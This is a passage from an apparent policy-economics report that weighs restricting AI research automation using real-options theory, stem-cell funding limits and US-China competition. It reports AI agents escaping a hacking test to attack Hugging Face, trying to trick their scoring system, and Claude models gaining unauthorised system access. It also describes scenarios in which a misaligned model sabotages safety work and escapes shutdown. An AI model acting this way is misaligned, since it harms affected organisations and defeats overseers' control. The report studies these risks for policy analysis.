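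Hanemann's comparison of what later information is worth after each choice shows the reason. In Pindyck's example, the news in year ten is worth $0.251 billion to a government that deferred, nothing to one that adopted an irreversible policy, and $0.184 billion to one that adopted a policy but can recover 90% of its cost. When 90% is recoverable, deferring therefore has an informational advantage of only $0.067 billion, which is less than the $0.165 billion cost of the delay.

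Pindyck adds that firms and consumers who expect a possible repeal would probably postpone some of their spending on compliance, which would increase φ. But firms that postpone compliance may also keep polluting in the meantime, which would offset some of the benefit. The model leaves this out by assuming that emissions stop immediately.

### Choosing how strict to be, and when

Pindyck also lets the government choose how much to cut emissions. Each ton costs more to eliminate than the one before, starting at $4,000, and eliminating all emissions would cost $3 billion. If the government acts now, it should cut 108,333 tons a year, about a third of emissions. After deferring, it should cut 212,500 tons if the damage proves high but only 4,167 if it proves low. Deferring is better by $68 million. If the first ton costs only $1,000 to eliminate, acting now is better by $76 million, so cheap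 initial cuts favour acting early.

This comparison excludes a modest cut now followed by a stricter one later. Pindyck defends the single-step assumption on political grounds, arguing that policies are hard to adopt and hard to change once in place.

In the continuous-time version, the government can act at any moment while the damage per ton keeps changing. If damage is proportional to the amount of pollution, the solution in Pindyck's 1998 paper is the Dixit–Pindyck threshold from the previous section. With the 4% interest rate and 20% volatility used there, and no trend in the damage, the benefits must again reach twice the cost before the government should act. In the example above, they would have to rise from $2.5 billion to $4 billion. The pollutant's decay rate again affects the size of the benefits, but not the multiple.

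The 2001 paper adds random changes in the amount of pollution and lets damage rise with its square. Pindyck again found that benefits had to be more than twice the cost at 20% volatility. When pollution was already high, uncertainty about its future amount had little effect compared with uncertainty about how much harm it would do. But Balikcioglu, Fackler and Pindyck (2011), in *Solving optimal timing problems in environmental economics*, reported a subtle error in work of this kind. Some of the exact formulas Pindyck published in 2000 and 2002 were wrong, so they solved the problems numerically instead. The factor of two in the proportional case still holds because it follows directly from the Dixit–Pindyck rule, but the figures from the more elaborate model are not reliable.

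Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find that the decision depends on both the type and the amount of uncertainty. When uncertainty is small, they find no simple irreversibility effect, because the two irreversibilities have opposite effects on the decision.

In his 2006 survey, Pindyck explains why these continuous-time models tend to favour deferral. Adopting the policy commits society to a large sunk cost for a permanent cut in emissions, while a brief deferral adds only a short period of emissions, and the government can reconsider at any moment. This reasoning assumes that nothing terrible happens during the delay and that the government can see the situation clearly enough to respond. Pindyck's decision maker observes environmental quality perfectly, as Pablo Garcia points out, but no regulator can observe AI capabilities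 that well.

### When the damage comes suddenly

A small chance of disaster during the delay can reverse the result. In the base case, deferring is better by only $87 million. Suppose that ten more years of pollution also bring a 1% chance of a disaster whose losses have a present value of $10 billion. Adopting now would prevent the disaster, but the information that arrives in year ten would come too late to help. The expected loss from waiting is $100 million, which exceeds the $87 million advantage of deferring, so the government should adopt now.

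Dikos and Sgouridis, in *Double Hull Phase-In in the Maritime Industry*, studied the US requirement that new oil tankers have double hulls, introduced after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. They first applied Pindyck's model, in which pollution changes gradually, and found that the rule's benefits would have to be between 2.59 and 10.18 times its cost, depending on how much oil was already in the sea. When they added a jump process, in which large spills occur suddenly and at random, the required ratio fell to 2.16.

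The direction of the change is plausible, since every year of delay now carries a risk of a large spill. Its size is much less certain. The calculation with jumps leaves out uncertainty about how costly the damage will be, and that omission might lower the ratio even without jumps. The spills also increase the average amount of oil, so the result does not isolate the effect of suddenness. Both ratios use the kind of formulas that Balikcioglu and colleagues corrected. Even the lower ratio would not have justified the rule on the estimates that Dikos and Sgouridis cite, which put the benefits of double hulls at less than half their cost.

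Pindyck's 2006 survey describes a model by Harry Clarke and William Reed in which pollution may trigger a collapse that permanently reduces everyone's welfare to zero, a far greater loss than even a very large oil spill. How much people should pollute depends on how the hazard of collapse responds to pollution. If the hazard is the same however much they pollute, they should pollute more, because by holding back they would give up some benefits without delaying the collapse. If it rises steeply with pollution, they should pollute less. If it rises slowly, the answer could be either. Similarly, the case for restricting AI research automation depends on how much a restriction would lower the hazard, not just on how high the hazard is.

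The result is clearer when the tipping point is unknown. In a model by Tsur and Zemel, a disaster occurs when pollution reaches an unknown critical level. The best policy is strongly cautious and keeps pollution within a fixed range.

Studies of climate policy differ along the same lines. Pindyck found that studies that left out catastrophes gave some support for moving slowly, while those that included them supported stricter policies if the danger depended strongly on emissions. But economists had mostly assumed these catastrophes rather than inferred them from evidence, so Pindyck concluded that research had not yet settled how quickly to act.

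### When the prospect of learning justifies more caution

Pindyck's results depend on the chosen numbers. Other economists have looked for general conditions under which the irreversibility effect holds.

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, compares people who face the same uncertainty but expect different amounts of information. One source is more informative than another if everyone would do at least as well using it. For all-or-nothing choices, if it is best to hold back from an irreversible step when little information is coming, it is also best when more is coming. This is because better information can raise the value of holding back but doesn't change the value of a step that rules out any later choice.

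This result requires an option that keeps every later choice open. A government has no such option if restricting and deferring are both partly irreversible. More information then raises the value of the two options by different amounts, which is why either can be the better choice in Pindyck's example.

For choices of degree, Epstein's condition concerns how much a slightly larger first step adds to the value of later decisions. This added value depends on the decision maker's beliefs when those decisions are made, and better information spreads out the possible beliefs. If the added value is a convex function of those beliefs, the spread raises its average, so the prospect of better information justifies a larger first step. If it is concave (its graph never bends upwards), that prospect justifies a smaller one. If it is neither, the prospect can justify a larger or a smaller step, depending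 on the information.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to pave for highways. The planner can pave more later but can never restore the farms. As in the land example, better information makes undeveloped land more valuable, so the planner should pave less today.

Another example shows how the effect can fail. A person divides their wealth among three periods, and money spent in one period is not available later. Expecting better information about investment returns is a reason to save more now, because the person can invest the savings more wisely. But it also means they will be better off later, which is a reason to spend more now. The outcome depends on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person grows richer. The person should save more if it is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly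 1.

In simulations for *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) found that this failure comes from unwillingness to shift consumption between periods, not from dislike of risk. They consider this exception, noted in the previous section, somewhat special because analysts normally add up discounted benefits across periods, as Pindyck does.

They also show that the more flexible choice is not always obvious. A firm may have to order machines before it knows the price of its product. If it can easily hire workers to do the machines' job, ordering few machines keeps its options open. Otherwise, a larger order gives it more freedom to expand production later.

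*Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) considers both irreversibilities together. A government that expects to learn more may want to emit less today, to avoid permanent damage, or to invest less in pollution control, to avoid buying equipment it turns out not to need. According to Pindyck's survey, which effect is stronger depends on how quickly the pollution decays compared with how quickly the equipment wears out, and on the expected benefit of cutting emissions. In a separate climate model, Kolstad found that only the irreversibility of the equipment spending mattered, because warming was so slow that the government could always make up for past emissions by cutting slightly more later.

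Alistair and David Ulph studied the same problem in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997). As Pindyck summarises their work and Kolstad's, irreversible damage should affect today's decision if it could plausibly constrain what the government will want to do later. A government can cut emissions to zero but cannot easily make them negative, so it has a reason to emit less now if it might one day learn that there is already too much pollution in the air. If it would still want some emissions after the worst plausible news, this constraint would never bind. It may still have a reason to start early if the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply, because two moderate cuts are then cheaper than one drastic cut. AI systems that had escaped human control would be an extreme example of a binding constraint, since a government would want to undo what it had permitted and could not.

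Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, consider a product that may cause damage in the future, while scientific progress gradually reveals how much. They find that the prospect of this progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Absolute risk aversion measures how much people dislike a small gamble, and prudence measures how strongly they respond to a riskier future by saving more. If u is the utility, or wellbeing, that people get from consumption, absolute risk aversion is −u″/u′ and prudence is −u‴/u″, where the primes denote derivatives.

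With the utility function from Epstein's savings example, a person who consumes c and has relative risk aversion γ (gamma) has absolute risk aversion γ/c and prudence (γ + 1)/c. Prudence is more than twice absolute risk aversion only if γ + 1 > 2γ, which means that γ must be below 1, the same threshold that Epstein found. Economists often assume that γ is about 2. In that case, the prospect of learning is a reason for less prevention today, because people who expect to manage a danger better in future have less need to make sacrifices now.

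Narain and colleagues object that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the prospect of learning could justify more caution even where the condition fails. Their objection applies when the added value in Epstein's theorem is neither convex nor concave, because the theorem is then inconclusive. It does not apply when γ is above 1 in the savings example, because the theorem shows that the effect is then reversed. Gollier and Treich also doubt that economics strongly supports the intuition that more uncertainty should lead people to preserve more flexibility, because other effects interfere, including people's willingness to save more when the future becomes less certain.

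## What unchecked acceleration could make unrecoverable

The sunk benefit of restricting AI research automation depends on how much of the damage from acceleration would be permanent. People who warn that acceleration cannot be undone may have four losses in mind. Humans might permanently lose control of AI systems. Model weights and research methods might spread to people from whom they could never be recovered. AI might advance faster than governments can respond. The economy and the armed forces might come to depend on AI so heavily that stopping would do too much harm. These losses differ in how reversible they are and in how much a restriction would help prevent them.

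### Losing control of AI systems

Loss of control would probably happen in stages. First, training produces a model that pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example because it was rewarded for high scores rather than for honest work. The developer does not notice and uses the model for AI research. The model can then sabotage safety work or train its successor to share its aims, which is one reason the AI Futures Project wants to keep the newest models out of AI research for a time. The successor is more capable and does more of the research, so people check less of it. Eventually some copies run unmonitored, and nobody can switch them off.

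It is hard to say when the effects of unchecked acceleration become irreversible. The AI Futures Project lists possible thresholds. An early one is when the head of an AI company can no longer turn off its data centre. Another is when the US government can no longer shut down the leading AI companies. A late one is when more than a billion people are dead. The group prefers the early thresholds because governments may lose the power to intervene long before a late one is reached. In that case, the option to restrict later would disappear before much visible damage had occurred.

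Some losses of control would be partly reversible. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Engineers could in principle clean or replace the machines, but only if they worked faster than the agents could reinfect them.

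Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also separates reversible from irreversible threats. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm of either kind "likely to be mitigated" if it comes from misalignment that is already known or that appears only in some contexts. If the harm comes from hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does, Anthropic considers mitigation only "somewhat likely", though it thinks such misalignment is very improbable in its current models.

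### Weights and methods that nobody can recall

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers, remove its safeguards and pass it on. To recall the model, a government would have to find every copy. Methods are even harder to recall, because researchers cannot unlearn a more efficient way to train models. Competitors can also learn from a model without stealing its weights, by training a new model on its answers (distillation).

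The copying is irreversible, but some of the harm fades. A stolen model that brings a rival level with the leader today is worth much less once the leader has built a better one, much like Pindyck's decaying pollutant. But the model's absolute abilities do not fade. If it can help someone make a biological weapon now, it will still be able to do so in ten years, and only better defences would reduce the danger.

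The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from secure against theft by states. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that if a company soon trains an AI able to replace its human researchers, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and maybe the weights. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) warns that theft or distillation could erase much or all of the American lead overnight. These are judgements about what could happen, and the analysts give no probabilities for them.

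Unrestricted automation increases what a thief can take if capabilities grow faster than security, though it does not cause the theft. A restriction can prevent this loss only for models that companies have not yet trained.

The spread of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also has benefits. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, engineers there tried to investigate using OpenAI's tools, but safeguards against misuse blocked them. According to Defense One (2026), they then turned to a Chinese open-weight model.

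### Progress faster than governments can respond

A government needs time to notice a danger, agree on what it means, pass a rule and enforce it. If AI speeds up AI research, these steps may take as long as before, but the technology advances further in the meantime.

For example, METR took 16 weeks, until 5 November, to publish its judgement that Anthropic's mid-July models might have crossed the early-warning threshold. METR had unusually good access to the company, and a government would still have needed to draft and pass a rule. The AI Futures Project expects the same problem at the next milestone. By the time people agree that AI has fully automated coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones.

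A government that realises it has fallen behind can pause research while it catches up, provided that companies and their AI systems still obey, so falling behind is not irreversible in itself. The permanent damage would come from whatever happened before the pause, so a slow response mainly makes the other losses more likely.

### Dependence on AI

Dependence on AI would grow gradually. A firm gives work to AI, stops hiring people to do it, and after some years has no staff who know how. Armed forces have another reason to keep AI running if their enemies use it. Parrack suggests that the United States has enough computing power to field several AI defenders for every Chinese AI attacker. A country that relied on such defenders could not safely switch them off.

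Stopping would remain possible throughout, but it would become harder. Firms can rehire and people can retrain, so a loss of staff and skills is more reversible than the theft of a model or a loss of control. The evidence that this loss would occur is also mostly indirect.

Even the pause that the AI Futures Project proposes would leave existing AI running, so dependence on today's models is not a great obstacle to a later restriction. A bigger obstacle might be dependence on continued progress, because investors who paid for data centres expecting better models would lose money and oppose the rule.

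### State hazard and step hazard

Whether slowing down makes a catastrophe less likely depends on where the danger comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model on the distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in 2014 between state hazard and step hazard. State hazard is the danger per month of having a system with a given level of capability, so the total danger grows the longer a company runs the system. Step hazard is the danger from each advance to a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how quickly.

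Let F stand for capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over a period of rapid progress. At each level, h(F) is the state hazard per month, t′(F) is the number of months spent per unit of capability, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit. Without pauses or improvements in safety, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫₀¹ h(F)·t′(F) dF + ∫₀¹ k(F) dF,

and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. Slowing down raises t′(F), which makes the first integral larger. The second integral does not contain t′(F), so it stays the same.

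Suppose that a company makes six advances, each with a step hazard of 0.04, and that running its current model always has a state hazard of 0.005 a month. At full speed, the company makes one advance every three months.

| Pace | Advances | Months | Cumulative hazard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 | 18 | 0.33 | 28% |
| Half speed, first 18 months | 3 | 18 | 0.21 | 19% |
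| Half speed, all six advances | 6 | 36 | 0.42 | 34% |

Halving the speed lowers the risk over the first 18 months because the company makes fewer advances. But by the time it has made all six, the total risk is higher than at full speed. Slowing down by itself postpones step hazard and adds state hazard. It lowers the total only if people use the extra time to make the systems safer, or if the company never makes the remaining advances. In this example, safety work would have to cut the cumulative hazard by more than about a fifth to bring it below the full-speed level.

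State hazard normally rises with capability, so extra months are less dangerous while the models are still weak. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but the existing models keep running. To reduce state hazard, a company has to monitor its models better, limit what they can do or withdraw them. If someone has stolen the weights, ordering the developer to withdraw the model would not end the state hazard, because the stolen copy would still be running.

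### How large the danger is, and how soon

Nobody has measured either hazard. The AI Futures Project's 75% chance of AI takeover during an 18-month takeoff (a period of rapid progress) is only an illustration. The group said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend).

A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or about 1.39, which averages 0.077 a month. The danger would probably not be spread evenly. Gan assumed that it rises steeply with capability, and found that three quarters of the cumulative hazard then falls in the last three months. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 at the start to 1.20 at the end, when the chance of catastrophe within a month would be about 70%. The exact timing depends on the curves Gan chose. But if the danger does rise this steeply,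 a government could see little sign of it for a year and then have only weeks to act.

Other estimates are much lower. Gan cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%. These estimates do not directly contradict the 75% figure, which assumes a full-speed takeoff.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) see no scientific consensus on the probability of catastrophe, but argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges states to act anyway. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which states should not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. The principle gives less guidance when the preventive measure may also be irreversible.

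The risk from existing models appears low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low in July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

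If limited capability keeps the risk low, that protection will weaken as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Mythos 5 occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. But the tests were not hard enough to put an upper limit on its abilities. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, which makes it hard to bound the risk even a few months ahead.

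Lifland and colleagues now expect the protection to be short-lived. In November 2026, they used several methods to forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

| Method | Date for AI that can replace the best researchers |
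|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the trend in the share of Anthropic's tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| The group's own model, adjusted to match the current speed-up from AI | February 2027 |

The biggest influence on the forecast was METR's October estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated from it that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. The surprise is a reason both to expect faster progress and to trust their model less. They are still unsure why it was wrong. The methods in the table are not independent, because several use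 data from Anthropic. METR also cautioned that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### Would bottlenecks keep progress gradual?

Research needs chips and experiments as well as ideas, so AI that thinks faster may not bring proportionally faster progress. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. Gan similarly assumes that four times the computing power doubles the speed.

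Gan's formula can be used to test how much such limits matter. In the basic scenario, the takeoff lasts 18 months. Computing power doubles every six months, and by the end the models do research ten times as fast with the same computing power. If the models stopped getting better at research, but the starting speed and the growth in computing power stayed the same, the takeoff would take about 30 months. If the models kept improving but computing power stopped growing, it would take about 32 months. If both stopped, it would take nearly seven years. On these assumptions, a single bottleneck would give governments about another year.

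Recent evidence on the pace of AI progress is mixed. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared actual progress with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to 75%, and they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to hold it back further. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the same scenario. Both findings could be right, because the February comparison covered many measures of progress and the November one covered only this acceleration.

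Gradual progress would give governments more time to respond and companies more time to secure their weights. It would do less about the other losses, because a stolen copy is permanent however slowly its developer built the model, and slower progress leaves more time for dependence to grow.

### What the incidents of 2026 reveal

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped onto the open internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. They seemed to be trying to get the highest possible test score, and spent much of their time trying to trick the scoring system. Parrack lists other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including one into a non-public Medicare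 statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity.

Other companies' models did similar things. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, which ran those tests, had deliberately allowed internet access.

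People recovered from all of these incidents. Amodei notes that the Hugging Face attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. The companies reacted without waiting for a law. OpenAI slowed its frontier development, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and later cancelled the release of a model. Cotra reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed their reinforcement learning to improve safety. The UK institute no longer allows internet access by default in such tests. All this supports deferring a restriction, because it suggests that visible failures lead to a quick response.

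Detection was slower. Until late August, when METR published an investigation that found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, people had believed there were only one or two. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth dated from January but was discovered only in August, in transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The delay seems to have done little harm, but seven months is more than twice the period in which Gan's scenario places most of the danger.

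Some people expect defenders to use their own AI against rogue AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that the Hugging Face attack tested this defense and showed it to be inadequate. One attack is limited evidence, especially since the defenders could not use OpenAI's tools.

A record of recoverable incidents is also weak evidence that the next one will be recoverable. Suppose each incident has an independent 1% chance of being unrecoverable. A run of 100 recoverable incidents would then be unsurprising, with a probability of 37%, yet the next 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one unrecoverable incident. A much longer run would be more reassuring, but only if later incidents resembled earlier ones.

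They may not, because the agents will be more capable. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm with a similar degree of misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. Cotra wrote after the investigation that "another jump like this could put us in very dangerous territory", as Defense One reported. The agents probably did so little damage in 2026 because their abilities were limited, and AI research automation is meant to increase those abilities. Their limited abilities are also the main reason Jurkovic and colleagues consider the present risk low.

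## What a restriction could permanently cost

A restriction on AI research automation could cause the United States to lose part of its lead over China, some of its researchers and some of its investment. It would also postpone the benefits of faster progress. Only the losses that repeal would not reverse are sunk costs. Pindyck's pollution example showed that the size of sunk costs can determine whether to act now or defer.

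### How a temporary rule can do permanent damage

Economists call it hysteresis when the effects of a temporary shock remain after the shock ends. In 1989 Avinash Dixit showed how sunk costs produce it. As in the Dixit–Pindyck rule, a firm that cannot recover the cost of entering a market should hold out for more than a bare profit before entering. Once in, it should tolerate some losses before leaving, because it would have to pay again to return. The firm therefore has an entry threshold and a lower exit threshold, and between them it keeps doing whatever it is already doing.

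Suppose a research laboratory costs $500 million to set up and $100 million a year to run, and the owner would recover nothing by closing it. Yearly revenue has a volatility of 20% and no trend, and the interest rate is 4%, as in the earlier example of the Dixit–Pindyck threshold. An owner who ignored uncertainty would open the laboratory once revenue passed $120 million, which covers the running costs and 4% interest on the set-up cost, and would close it when revenue fell below $100 million.

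To find Dixit's thresholds, let P be yearly revenue in units of $100 million, and let A and B be constants. A closed laboratory is worth A·P², the value of being able to open it later. An open laboratory is worth 25P − 25 + B/P, where 25P − 25 is the present value of its revenue minus its running costs and B/P is the value of being able to close it. At the entry threshold, the open laboratory must be worth 5 units more than the closed one, to cover the set-up cost. At the exit threshold, the two must be worth the same. At both thresholds, the two values must also have the same derivative with respect to P. These four conditions give an entry threshold of $195 million and an exit threshold of $65 million.

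Now suppose the laboratory is open and earning $130 million. If a restriction cuts its revenue to $60 million, the owner closes it. When the government lifts the restriction, revenue returns to $130 million, which would have kept the laboratory open but is too little to justify reopening it. A milder restriction that cut revenue to $80 million would have done no lasting damage. Dixit's calculation assumes that revenue is as likely to stay low as to recover, so an owner who expected the restriction to end soon would keep the laboratory open even with revenue below $65 million.

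Foreign competitors face the same thresholds. If the restriction raises a foreign laboratory's prospective revenue from $130 million to $200 million, its owner will open it and keep it open after revenue falls back.

### How much of the lead a restriction would use up

The AI Futures Project judges that the American lead in raw capability is about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered, and a halt would cut off the supply of new ones. In July, Chris McGuire gave a similar estimate of the lead, six to eight months, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). American and British government testers had just put Kimi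 K3, probably the most capable Chinese model at the time, about six months behind in hacking ability.

The gap between Chinese and American models has been shrinking without any restriction. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by 6% in June, compared with an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October, though China Daily is a state newspaper. These percentages do not convert into months, and they can shrink simply because the best models are nearing the maximum score on a test. Still, if the American lead is already shrinking, some of the lead lost during a restriction would have been lost anyway and is not a cost of the restriction.

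Most of the proposals would use up much less of the lead than a full halt. Lifland modelled a 60-to-90-day waiting period for every improvement from January 2027. It delayed full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day period, if the company kept to it throughout the takeoff, would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively. Its six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that ordinary safety rules would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%.

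A five-month delay would use up most of the American lead if China kept up its present pace, but China would probably slow down too, because its companies would have weaker American models to learn from. However, Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and the American lead is much shorter than that.

### Whether the United States could win the lead back

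In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that a lead of a few months is the wrong thing to protect, because the durable American advantage is computing power. The United States has about nine times as much of it as China. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, and Parrack estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

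If that is right, a lost lead is largely recoverable. Suppose China would need 12 months to reach the American frontier without new American models to copy, and a six-month halt uses up half of that lead. If American research then resumes at 1.9 times the Chinese speed, the United States gains 0.9 months on China every month and would recover the lost six months in just under seven.

Parrack adds that computing power matters even if the two countries' models are equally good, because it determines how many copies each country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) made the same argument, treating AI systems as "virtual employees" whose number depends on available chips, and put the ratio at about ten to one. In Parrack's example, China puts half its computing power into research. If the United States matched that amount, it would have 8.5 units left for other uses,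 17 times China's remaining half unit.

But the United States already has this advantage, and its lead has not been growing by anywhere close to 0.9 months a month. Either Parrack's estimate of research speed is too high, or copying cancels much of the benefit. So seven months is probably too optimistic, since China would start copying again as soon as American companies released better models.

The national ratio also overstates any one American company's advantage. Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its computing power and the United States does not. If four American companies split the US total equally and China ran a single project, each company would have 2.25 times as much computing power as the Chinese project, but on Parrack's scaling its research would be only about 1.5 times as fast.

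The advantage also depends on export controls. Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its controls and stops distillation. In the other, it does neither and Chinese companies catch up. If the gap between leading companies shrank in line with the national ratio, it would close when that ratio reached about 2.6 to 1. The controls already fail in some cases. McGuire notes that, according to the White House, Kimi K3's developer trained it on banned American chips in Thailand.

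China could also try to reduce its need for chips or make better ones. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described how Chinese companies store models in less precise number formats to save memory and computing power. American companies do this too, so it narrows the gap only to the extent that Chinese companies do it better. Making advanced chips is harder. In *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project expects Chinese manufacturers to take many years to catch up, largely because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that the best chips require. On that view, the United States would keep its advantage in computing power through a restriction of a year or two, provided the controls held.

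### Copying and the value of a lead

Theft and distillation make any lead less secure, which weakens the case against a restriction as well as the case for one. A country that can copy the newest model may catch up whether or not the leader slows down. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and there is a 50% chance that a rival will steal the latest model and erase the lead. The expected lead is three months. If a restriction reduced the lead to four months, but companies used the time to cut the chance of theft to 20%, the expected lead would rise to 3.2 months. The AI Futures Project makes this argument without numbers. It suggests that slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead once AI becomes superhuman.

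The argument fails if companies do not use the time to improve security. It also applies less to distillation, which works through ordinary access to a model. McGuire doubts that the United States can stop distillation completely, but points out that it reproduces only part of the training process. Chinese companies still need a lot of computing power for the rest, and for running the finished model. McGuire proposes cutting off their access to American chips, which the United States could do with or without a restriction on its own companies.

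On this evidence, most of the lead lost in a halt of a few months could be recovered, but a halt of more than about a year could eliminate the lead entirely. The loss would become permanent if a rival responded by using its temporary advantage to gain something it could keep.

### Researchers: the limits on stem-cell funding

On 9 August 2001, the US government limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study newer lines with non-federal money. The government repealed the limits in March 2009.

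Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect by tracking citations to 16 important early articles in the field. They compared citations by American and foreign authors before and after 2001, then made the same comparison for RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. Both fields grew out of American breakthroughs in 1998, but the funding limits did not apply to RNA interference. Furman and colleagues decided against using other stem-cell research as the main benchmark because scientists who gave up on embryonic cells might have moved into it.

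American output was 35–40% below the level expected without the policy. Most of the shortfall came in 2001–2003, and American research recovered between 2004 and 2007. Researchers at elite universities recovered almost completely, apparently because they found other funding. The shortfall was also smaller for papers with foreign collaborators. But the recovery in yearly output did not replace the papers missing from earlier years, so American research still lost time.

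Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted publications up to 2010 and found no significant effect on total American output. The two studies are compatible, since Vakili and colleagues also saw an early lag, which affected few papers because the field was still tiny. The following table shows shares of world publications in their data, with other countries grouped by how freely they allowed work on embryonic stem cells.

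| Authors' country | Embryonic stem cells, 1999–2010 | Other stem cells, 1999–2010 | RNA interference, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Countries with tight constraints | 11% | 28% | 25% |

American scientists kept their share partly because state governments replaced some of the federal money, providing $250 million in 2007. Almost 30% of their papers had foreign co-authors, disproportionately from countries with flexible policies. The United States also started from a strong position. According to the Harvard Stem Cell Institute's *The impact of federal policy on global competition in stem cell research*, most of the world's stem-cell scientists and companies are American.

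The bottom row of the table is probably a better guide to AI. Countries in that group, such as Germany and Japan, typically made research on embryonic stem cells illegal instead of withholding public money. Their share of the field was less than half their share of the comparison fields. A rule on how AI companies use their own computers would be closer to those laws than to the American funding limits, because private money could not be used to get around it. The data end while the constraints were still in force, so they do not show how much of the lost share would have returned after repeal.

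There is also some sign of the foreign entry that Dixit's thresholds predict. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people working on regenerative medicine said American reluctance had given them a real chance in the field.

### Industry: the export controls on satellites

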